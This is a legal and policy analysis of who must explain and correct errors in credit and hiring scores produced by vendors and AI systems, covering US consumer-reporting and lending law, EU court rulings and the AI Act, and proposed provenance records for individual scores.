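The decision-maker chose to rely on the score, set the cut-off and knows what is at stake. It can also ask the applicant for a bank statement, which a producer usually can't. A decision-maker that could blame the vendor's model would have little reason to buy a good one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

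Some evidence suggests that making the decision-maker responsible changes what it does. US fair lending laws forbid discrimination in credit and apply to lenders, but not to companies that sell credit scores. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 people who work with these laws, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Everyone who worked at a covered institution described a unit responsible for compliance, and nearly all thought they had to test their models for discrimination. They may have described their employers too favorably. Liability without inspections might also achieve much less, because the main reason for this work was that government examiners routinely inspect lenders, whether or not anyone has complained.

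The decision-maker can't see inside the model that produced the score. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a regulated company may not know about a risk in the AI it uses: its suppliers may keep the risk confidential, they may not know about it themselves, or it may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Even if a lender has to pay for a fault in someone else's model, it can't repair the fault.

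The producer of a score can catch a software fault more cheaply than a lender can, and one repair helps everyone the producer scores. Suppose a fault gives one applicant in 1,000 a wrong score, and each wrong score costs the applicant $6,000, for an expected loss of $6 per score. The producer could catch the fault with tests that cost $1 per score, while a lender would need a manual review at $40 per applicant. If only the lender is liable, it will pay claims rather than check, because that costs less, and the producer has no reason of its own to run the tests. The producer will run them if it is liable. Lenders could try to require the tests by contract, but a small lender that buys from one of three bureaus probably has to accept the bureau's terms.

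However, producers don't control how others use their scores. Experian's codes were accurate when Fannie Mae's software misread them. A producer also can't easily match its price to the stakes, because lenders may use the same $10 score to set a credit card limit or decide on a mortgage. Raymond Rydman, a borrower in the Experian case, estimated that a delayed mortgage cost him about $55,000, which is the price of 5,500 scores. A producer liable for every such loss might raise its prices sharply or refuse to sell scores for large loans.

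Under joint liability, the person harmed can claim the whole loss from either company, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. She doesn't have to find out where the fault arose. That task falls to the companies, which have the logs and contracts she lacks. If one company is bankrupt, the other bears the loss instead of her.

Joint liability can be unfair to a careful company, which may have to pay for a bankrupt partner's mistake. Lenders might respond by avoiding new or small producers, even good ones. The person suing must still prove that the score was wrong and that it changed the decision.

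Reed and colleagues prefer to keep the regulated company primarily responsible while giving its suppliers duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems a fair way to divide the cost of compensation among the companies. It works less well as a rule about whom the victim can sue, because she would need to know each company's contribution before choosing a defendant.

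### What a refused applicant learns in the United States

Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires anyone who takes an adverse action based even partly on a consumer report to notify the person affected. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. It must also include any credit score the decision-maker used, with the score's key factors, and tell the person about their rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute it. A lender that approves a loan on materially worse terms than many of its customers get must generally send a similar notice.

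These duties are light. A decision-maker isn't liable for breaking them if it can show that it had reasonable procedures for complying, and most courts have held that only regulators can enforce them.

The duty to give reasons comes from a different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender can't just cite internal policies or say that she didn't reach a qualifying score on its own scoring system.

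What a person learns therefore depends on the kind of decision and on whether the information came from a consumer reporting agency.

| Decision | What the FCRA and Regulation B require |
|---|---|
| Lender refuses because of a consumer report | The agency's name, any credit score used, its key factors, and specific reasons for the refusal |
| Lender refuses because of information from a company that is not an agency | Specific reasons and, on written request, the nature of the information |
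| Employer rejects because of a consumer report | A copy of the report beforehand and the agency's name afterwards, but no reasons |
| Employer rejects because of information from a company that is not an agency | Nothing |

The source of a record can matter even when its contents are the same. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history: a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained it. The difference is larger in hiring. If the court in *Kistler* decides that Eightfold is not an agency, applicants whom employers reject because of its scores will fall in the last row of the table.

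### How an explanation can fall between two companies

Suppose a lender's model combines an applicant's income, her debts and a "cash-flow score" from a vendor. The vendor has attached another person's payday loans to her record, so her score is low and the lender refuses her a loan. The lender gives "cash-flow score" as its reason.

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but not how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence". It could therefore argue that a vendor's score was simply one of the factors in its own system.

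The applicant could reply that citing another company's score as a reason is no more specific than the statement the regulation rejects. That seems the better argument, since a lender could otherwise avoid giving reasons by buying its scores from outside. The commentary also says that when a system has several components, the reasons must come from the component the applicant failed. But it discusses components of one lender's system and does not say what happens when the applicant fails a component that belongs to someone else.

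If the lender's reading prevails, nobody has to tell her about the payday loans, which the lender doesn't know about. If the vendor is an agency, she can ask for her file and may find the loans there, but the vendor doesn't have to show her the score or explain how the loans affected it, unless the score counts as a credit score. If the vendor is not an agency, the lender only has to disclose the "nature" of the information, and only if she asks in writing.

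The key factors that come with an ordinary credit score explain the score, not the refusal, and under the commentary, listing them does not satisfy the lender's duty to give reasons for refusing an applicant. If the lender refused the applicant because of delinquent debts, it must say so separately. She may then receive two lists, one from each law, and have to work out how they relate.

### Which federal guidance still stands

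*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) states that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them easily. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender using AI could not tick the closest item on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if that item did not accurately describe the real reason.

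The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the same day as the circular on hiring scores. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew together.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that the CFPB's withdrawal of its guidance changed little in law. The statutes, Regulation B and its official commentary remain in force. The CFPB did not criticise any particular document in its notice, and described the withdrawal as a chance to review them all. NCLC represents consumers' interests, but the text supports it on this point, because the rule against citing a failed score is in the regulation itself. The withdrawal matters more for enforcement, because the CFPB said it did not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from withdrawn guidance.

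Liput (2026) says in a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, that the agency issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. The description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular, and new guidance would fit badly with the CFPB's stated policy of issuing guidance only to reduce burdens on companies. Lenders would be wiser to rely on Regulation B.

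The CFPB has also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, through a rule in force since 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself forbids such practices, and that the rule doesn't settle whether the Act does so. The change concerns discrimination, so a lender still has to explain a refusal, but it has less reason to test whether a score it buys works equally well for different groups.

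### SCHUFA: when producing a score is itself a decision

In an EU case, a lender and a credit bureau could each say that the other was responsible for explaining why a borrower had been refused. The lender had turned her down after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what information it held about her and to delete what she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

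The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Most of these exceptions require safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

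In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to begin, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case.

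The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the person the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The lender would owe it but generally couldn't provide it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. American law leaves a similar gap, and the adverse action notice informs the applicant of it but doesn't close it.

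The ruling is hard to apply because the producer's duties depend on how its customers use the score. Bank A might automatically refuse every applicant who scores below 680, while Bank B gives the same score to a loan officer who often departs from it. Under the ruling, the producer has made a decision about Bank A's applicant but perhaps not about Bank B's, and it may not know how either bank uses the score. It could ask its customers or, to be safe, treat every score as a decision.

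Longer chains are even harder to handle. If a hiring agent combines scores from ten vendors and weights them about equally, an employer may almost always follow the agent's ranking while nobody draws strongly on any one vendor's score. The company that produces the final ranking would be covered if it is separate from the employer, but a vendor that confused two applicants with the same name might not be.

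### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the producer must explain

In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice.

In February 2025 the Court held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

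Such an explanation would have helped the applicant with the payday loans by showing her that her cash-flow score would have been much higher without them. But it covers only the producer's step. A person usually wants to know what would have changed the final decision, which also depends on the lender's model. Hopkins and colleagues showed that errors can grow quickly when companies combine separate explanations of this kind.

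Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, not the company, then weighs the company's secrets against the person's rights case by case. The producer can therefore keep a formula from its competitors while still disclosing it to the authority or court. This is practical, but someone who wants to know why a phone company refused them a small contract may have to start a legal dispute to find out.

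### Suppliers, providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, divides duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. When an employer uses a vendor's match score, the vendor is normally the provider and the employer is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so these duties may not apply to a vendor's "likely fraud" flag, even if the flag is usually wrong.

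Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or adapts a system made for something else to a high-risk purpose. An employer that turns a general-purpose assistant into a hiring agent could therefore take on the provider's duties, including testing and technical documentation. The original company must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Thomson Reuters stayed outside the FCRA in a similar way, by ruling out uses that the statute regulates.

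The same article requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are generally exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The written agreement can reduce the problem of each company seeing only its own part of the system, but the Act leaves most of the agreement's terms to the companies, and a small hiring vendor may have little influence over a large AI company.

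Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. It must make sure any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. A deployer that misread a scale on which 1 is best would probably be breaking the duty to follow instructions, but one that received a wrong score with no sign of a problem would probably have complied.

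Article 86 gives a person the right to have the deployer explain a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. Together with the two Court rulings, it would let a borrower ask the bank why it refused her and the bureau how it calculated her score.

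The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. Companies therefore probably have another year before Articles 25 and 26 bind them. It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed too, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, which the postponement also covers. The GDPR rights already apply.

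### Whether a refused borrower can claim compensation

None of these explanations compensates a person for losing a house. The EU's new Product Liability Directive appears to offer compensation, because it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without the injured person having to prove carelessness. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

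Parts of the directive suit AI well. Blycha and colleagues note that courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after its sale. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the whole loss from either. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

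The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble says that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves give rise to liability. A borrower who pays a higher interest rate or an applicant who is denied a job because of a wrong score has suffered pure economic loss and cannot claim under the directive. A patient could claim if they were injured because a hospital relied on a defective triage score.

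Article 82 of the GDPR offers a better route, letting people claim for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of the regulation. If several companies are involved in the same data processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it and can recover the others' shares afterwards, which is joint liability of the kind described earlier. A company is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

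Since SCHUFA, a borrower can more easily argue that a score producer breached the rules on automated decisions. She would still have to prove that the breach caused her loss, and a wrong score is not always a breach. The GDPR requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, which allows for honest mistakes much as the FCRA does. The score producer and the lender could also argue that calculating the score and deciding on the loan were separate processing, so neither should be liable for the other's part.

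The Commission had proposed another directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

US discrimination law has reached score producers by another route. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

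The federal laws Mobley relied on mostly bind employers, but they also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was an agent, because he had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. She was also concerned that employers could otherwise delegate hiring to a vendor and leave nobody liable for discrimination that no employer intended.

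The reasoning resembles that of the SCHUFA ruling, since in both cases the producer's responsibility grows as its customer leaves more of the decision to the score. The employer remains responsible too. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, concludes that any tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants may expose both the vendor and the employer to claims.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. In March 2026 she rejected the company's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that disproportionately affect older people. In June she held that California's discrimination law may apply to Workday's tools even when the job is elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that the company designs and runs them from California.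 She has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

Earlier in the same case, in May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality may protect some bias tests that Workday's lawyers had ordered, but not the underlying data on how the tools performed. Plaintiffs may therefore have to repeat an analysis that the producer has already done. But a vendor that had to hand over every unfavourable test might choose not to test at all.

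*Mobley* also applies only to errors that involve discrimination. If a vendor merges the records of two people with the same name and an employer rejects one of them, the mistake may have nothing to do with race, age or disability. In that case, the person has no discrimination claim against either company and would need to rely on a law about accuracy, such as the FCRA.

### Colorado's replacement law

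Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. Its 2024 Act, which never took effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, carry out risk assessments and give notices. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the Act would force it to express the state's views, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April, a federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Department of Justice and Colorado's attorney general, without ruling on whether the Act was constitutional.

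On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Epstein Becker Green, it drops the risk management programmes and annual assessments and focuses on notice and disclosure. Among the four tasks described at the start, this shifts the state's emphasis from prevention to explanation and correction.

Even as amended, Colorado's AI law requires more than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to clearly disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. Regulation B requires only the principal reasons for a refusal, and under the FCRA people dispute an item with the consumer reporting agency. Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the law to loan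 servicing and debt collection and explain when a company may decline a request for human review, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

The right to see all the data should help a customer when a bank's own system used a false late payment. It may help less when the bank bought a score, because the bank could show her the score, such as 642, without having the records behind it. She could then see that the score looked low but not which entry to correct.

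Under the court's timetable, xAI can ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules, so it could try again to block the law around the time the law takes effect.

Connecticut addresses a simpler problem, that applicants often don't know which vendor scored them. From October 2027, employers there that use covered AI systems to interact directly with applicants must tell them the product's trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses that data. Applicants will then at least know which company to ask about a mistake, even if it has no duty to answer.

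## Provenance and correction duties applied to AI models

Knowing which vendor scored a job applicant helps her only if the vendor can find out how the score was produced and who else received it. Most of the FCRA's duties could apply to AI vendors, but the vendors would need to keep records like a credit bureau's, and some of the duties would need to be reworded.

### The FCRA's duties one at a time

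| FCRA duty | What it would require of AI companies | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable procedures for accuracy | The vendor tests every change to its model and data code, and checks that it has the right person | Yes for data and software. For judgements, the vendor has to test predictions across many people |
| Disclosure of sources | The vendor tells the applicant where its data came from | Yes, if it also covers the score and the model version |
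| Relaying of disputes | An employer that can't settle a dispute forwards it, with the evidence, to the company that can | Yes, with one deadline for the whole chain |
| Deletion of what nobody can verify | The vendor withdraws any disputed score that it can't prove right | No for the score, yes for the facts behind it |
| Notice to earlier recipients | The vendor tells every company that received the wrong score | Needs change: notices should be automatic, and recipients should have to act on them |
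| Bar on reinsertion | The vendor stops deleted information from returning | Needs change: it should cover data that the vendor collects again from the web |

Even a company that meets the accuracy duty will let some errors through. In June 2026 a federal appeals court considered two background checks of one person that included a twin brother's speeding ticket. The screening company had searched a North Dakota court website by full name and date of birth, which the court held was reasonable, according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency’s reliance on court website as reasonable* (2026). Comparing dates of birth would have prevented many of TransUnion's false terrorist alerts, but it can't tell twins apart. An AI vendor with the same duty would make similar mistakes without breaking the law, so the duties that apply after an error matter more.

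Brown (2023) argued in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that companies using AI need a way to report problems back to the supplier best placed to fix them. The FCRA already works this way for resellers, which have five business days to forward a dispute. If an employer, the maker of its hiring agent and a score vendor each took five business days to pass a dispute on, three weeks would go by before anyone investigated, so a single deadline for all of them would be better.

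The duty to delete fits AI scores worst. Nobody can prove that an applicant deserved a 2 out of 5, so anyone with a low score could dispute it and have the vendor remove it. A workable version would require the vendor to withdraw a disputed score only if it couldn't show which data and model had produced it. Withdrawal can also leave the applicant worse off if the hiring agent treats a missing score as zero, so the vendor would have to tell the employer to assess her without a score.

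The FCRA makes a bureau notify earlier recipients only if the person asks and names them. This rule makes little sense for software, which can send a thousand notices as easily as one. Publishing a correction for recipients to look up isn't enough either. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, sampled retracted scientific papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The index marked 392 of these as retracted, yet 212 were cited by work published at least a year after the retraction. None of the 24 citations that Gracia could confirm mentioned the retraction.

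Corrected errors also return easily. The EU publishes corrections to its laws as separate documents and leaves the original text online. Gracia searched a public dataset for training legal models and found that 95.5% of 2,082 testable corrections were missing, leaving the errors in place. This figure depends on a search rule that Gracia revised after it failed its first check. A vendor that scrapes the web would have the same trouble with a false profile page, because deleting its own copy doesn't change the page and the next scrape brings the error back. The vendor would need to keep a record of what it had deleted and check new data against it. This works less well after another model has used the information because, as Hopkins and colleagues note, a model's outputs have no distinguishing marks that connect them to its provider.

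### What existing formats record

All of these duties depend on records, for which several formats already exist. A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that ordinary software bills of materials leave out much of the important information about datasets and models.

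Both formats now cover AI. SPDX's *AI* profile provides a standard way to document AI systems, including their models and datasets. In CycloneDX, a model's description can include its intended users, known limitations and error rate. One example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a word error rate of 3.2%, with a confidence interval of 3.0% to 3.5%. These documents are only as complete as the information behind them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tested an OWASP tool on models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The tool fills in each model's document from what its publisher has made public.

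In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. The list covers a system's producer, version, training methods, datasets and security, but has no element for an individual output, its recipients, its expiry or a dispute about it. This is reasonable for cybersecurity guidance, but it means that even a complete bill of materials for a hiring model would not show whether an applicant scored 2 or 4.

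A record in W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, shows which process produced an output, from what inputs, and who was responsible. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to prompts, responses and model calls, so that an engineer can trace how an agent's decision affected later steps. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues for also connecting each model output to the rule that turned it into an action. For a mortgage lender, that rule would include the cut-off of 680.

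A *signed attestation* is a statement with a digital signature, which shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The CycloneDX standard has a place for attestations about software, according to its publisher, Ecma International. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a signed attestation for each claim a model makes, recording the claim, its source, the model, the time and how to repeat the check. A lender could attach one to each reason for refusing a loan.

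A signature doesn't make a claim true. The bank in the mortgage example could sign the false report of a late payment in good faith, and rechecking it against the bank's ledger would show a match.

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a "Decision Bill of Materials" for tracing individual decisions, though no standards body has formally adopted it.

### A record for a single score

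A provenance record for one score could combine parts of these formats. The example below is a record for a score of 2 that a fictional hiring vendor gives an applicant.

| Field | Example | Closest existing equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The vendor, and the company whose language model it uses | Bills of materials, PROV |
| Model version | Matching model 4.2, data-preparation code 118 | Bills of materials |
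| Time | 9 November 2026, 14:05 | PROV, Pramana |
| Input sources | Her CV, and a public profile page copied on 2 November | PROV, Pramana |
| Meaning of the output | 0 to 5, with 5 the best; a blank means too little information | Bills of materials, but only the type of data |
| Intended use | Ordering applications for a recruiter to read, not automatic rejection | G7 list, CycloneDX |
| Known error rate | Used another person's data for 12 of 2,000 test applicants | CycloneDX, for the model as a whole |
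| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the job description changes | PROV can record when an item stopped being valid |
| Contact for disputes | An address and a deadline for replying | Contacts for the developer or for security problems |
| Log of recipients | The employer's hiring agent | No dedicated field |

The record also needs an identification number, or a later correction could not say which score it replaces.

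The record sometimes needs more than a single error rate. For a fraud flag, it should give the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the population on which the vendor measured them, so that the buyer can apply its own base rate.

Vendors might use the intended-use field to avoid responsibility. A company that sells to recruiters could write "not for hiring decisions" in every record and do nothing to enforce it. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, took steps to enforce its ban on such uses.

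The contact field may help applicants more than any other field. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs suing Eightfold say that applicants often do not know the company is involved and have no real chance to dispute its output before an employer uses it. Applicants never see the record, so the employer would have to give them the contact address.

The producer should keep the log of recipients. If the log were attached to the score, every employer could see where else an applicant had applied, and every competitor could see the vendor's customers.

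### The record and the false foreclosures

Fannie Mae's software read a payment code as a foreclosure when the borrowers had made a short sale. Attaching a definition to the code probably wouldn't have prevented this. Experian's manual already defined the code, and Fannie Mae knew that its rule caught accounts that weren't foreclosures. The bureaus also used several codes for short sales until 2013, so there was no single definition to attach.

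A definition that software could be tested against would have been more useful. According to Experian's manual, a foreclosure could never appear with a code 9. Experian could have published a sample short sale with the correct reading, and Desktop Underwriter would have failed that test. Somebody at Fannie Mae would still have had to run the test and fix the software.

A record attached to Fannie Mae's own finding would probably have helped the Zabriskies most. Their lenders saw the word "foreclosure". If the record had shown that the software had detected a code 9, which bureaus also used for short sales, a loan officer would have had good reason to believe Kristin Zabriskie when she said there had been no foreclosure. Kenneth Coke's bank worked this out by itself and made the loan. But a lender that needed to sell the loan to Fannie Mae might have refused anyway, because the recommendation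 would still have been "Refer with Caution".

### The record and Equifax's miscalculated scores

In 2022, Equifax's code for preparing the inputs to FICO's model had a fault, but the model hadn't changed. A record that gave only the FICO version would therefore have looked the same before, during and after the error. If the record had also included a version number for Equifax's code, a lender could have quickly listed every score it had received from the faulty version.

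If about 12% of the scores on that list were wrong, there were about seven correct scores for each wrong one, and lenders didn't have the inputs to tell them apart. Equifax had the inputs and recalculated the scores that year. With a log of recipients, it could have sent each lender the corrected scores as soon as it had them. For scores sold through resellers, it already had the lenders' names, because resellers must identify the end user before they buy a report.

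Finding every affected decision would have required the lenders' help. Only a lender knows its cut-off, its interest-rate bands and what else it considered, and it would have had to record which score it used for each application. Equifax also sold attributes to companies that calculated their own scores from them, and each of those companies would have had to recalculate its scores and send out notices. The two fields could therefore have identified nearly all the wrong scores, but not all the wrong decisions. They also wouldn't have revealed the fault itself.

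### A correction reaches a hiring agent

Suppose the invented vendor gave the applicant a 2 instead of a 4 because it had confused her with someone of the same name. The employer's hiring agent rejected her, and the vendor discovered the mistake three weeks later. Its correction notice should identify the score and give the old value, new value, reason and date. The vendor should also sign the notice, because otherwise an applicant could raise her own score by sending the agent a forged one.

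The notice should make clear whether the old score was wrong when the vendor sent it or whether the facts have changed since. If an applicant's score has risen because she gained a qualification last week, the employer's original rejection may have been right, but it wasn't if the vendor had used another person's data. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar problem on a platform where AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. When users revised an opinion, the platform couldn't distinguish corrections of an agent's mistake from changes of mind.

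Clear labels also help language models. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and the four larger models usually picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four models were right in 99 to 100% of cases. A hiring agent that finds scores of 2 and 4 in an applicant's file, with no dates or labels, faces the same problem as the models without labels.

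The agent then has to find everything it did because of the 2. It may have passed her over for a second job because it had rejected her for the first, without looking at the score again. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey, describes simulations in which agents' plans often stayed wrong when they checked only the decisions that had directly used a changed fact. The two models tested repaired their plans more reliably when they also followed links from one decision to the next. The instructions an agent gives need checking too. In another test the survey describes, an agent reported a bank's decision correctly, but its instructions to staff still allowed a larger fee waiver than the bank had approved.

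*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) uses the term *change provenance* for a record of which decisions depend on a fact that has since changed. With this record, a system can redo only the affected work. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) gives a worked example from genetics software. Two labels in a table of results were swapped, but all seven steps of the analysis still passed their mandatory checks. When a correction arrived, the system marked the table and the six results built on it as invalid, then recalculated them.

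Recalculating is more awkward when the results are places on a shortlist. With a score of 4, the applicant might come seventh on a list of ten, which would push the tenth person off. The employer has already promised that person an interview, so the simplest remedy is to hold an eleventh interview. The agent should reassess the applicant without seeing the old score of 2, because language models tend to grade closer to an earlier score when they see one. If someone else has taken the job, the employer can only tell the applicant what happened and consider her for the next opening.

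The employer should also keep the wrong score on record. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a proposal for how financial companies should vet merchants, recommends adding the correction and its reason to the original record instead of overwriting it. If the employer replaced the vendor's 2 with a 4, the rejection would look like the hiring agent's mistake. The proposal would also limit reliance on information as soon as someone credibly disputes it. Under that rule, the employer would put the applicant's rejection on hold while the vendor investigated.

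### A model trained on the wrong scores

A lender that trained its own model on incorrect credit scores can retrain it with the corrected scores, if it has received them and still has the training data. Retraining can be expensive, so researchers have developed *machine unlearning*, which adjusts an existing model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) evaluates these methods by how closely the result matches a model retrained without the bad data, and how much less computing they take than retraining.

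Unlearning usually requires the developer to know which data are bad (*COLUR*, 2025), and it can damage what the model learned from good data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad examples. A lender that could find only 700 of 1,000 miscalculated scores in its training data would be below that level. Retraining without the 700 wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the other 300 would still be there. The lender could use version numbers to find all 1,000 if it had copied those numbers into the training data along with the scores.

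*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for correcting a model when its training data no longer exist. The method uses a small set of examples with the same kind of error to estimate how the error changed the model, and then subtracts that change. It recovered much of the performance that models had lost to wrong labels. The lender would still need realistic examples of the error, which only Equifax could have supplied.

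A duty to repair trained models makes sense only for systematic errors, such as a software fault that affected thousands of scores. The duty could also require the lender to run the repaired model on the applicants it had refused, since repairing the model doesn't reverse those refusals.

### Objections to these duties

These duties would cover mistakes about identity, data or software, which a vendor can correct without deciding how good the applicant is. That holds even if, as vendors may argue, nobody can correct a prediction about one person because no fact shows what her score should have been. But the duties offer little to someone who gets a harsh score from a working model with the right data.

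Language models can score the same CV differently each time, so running the model again can't prove that the original score was a mistake. The vendor can still keep the score it sent, along with the settings, and measure how much the scores vary. If a CV gets a 3 in 75% of runs and a 2 in the rest, an applicant whom the model scores once has a 25% chance of missing a cut-off of 3. Using the median of five scores reduces that to about 10%. An applicant who disputes a 2 could reasonably ask for the extra runs.

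None of the ten fields contains a model's formula or weights, so trade secrets are a limited obstacle. A list of data sources could still help a competitor, in which case the vendor could give the details only to a regulator or a court, as the EU Court of Justice allowed in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares credit and consumer cases by how much of the evidence was accessible. All of it was accessible in the CFPB's case against Citibank, which ended with the bank paying $25.9 million. None was accessible in a dispute over Root's insurance prices, which was still unresolved. The cases differ in many other ways, including who brought them, so the comparison can't show that access caused the different outcomes.

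Cost is a stronger objection to reviewing disputes than to keeping records. If each record took up two kilobytes, a vendor that produced a million scores a day would need only two gigabytes of storage a day. But if 1% of the people scored disputed their scores and each dispute took ten minutes, the vendor would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Software could handle the simpler disputes, such as those about an outdated CV, and leave the reviewers to read evidence that contradicts the vendor's data.

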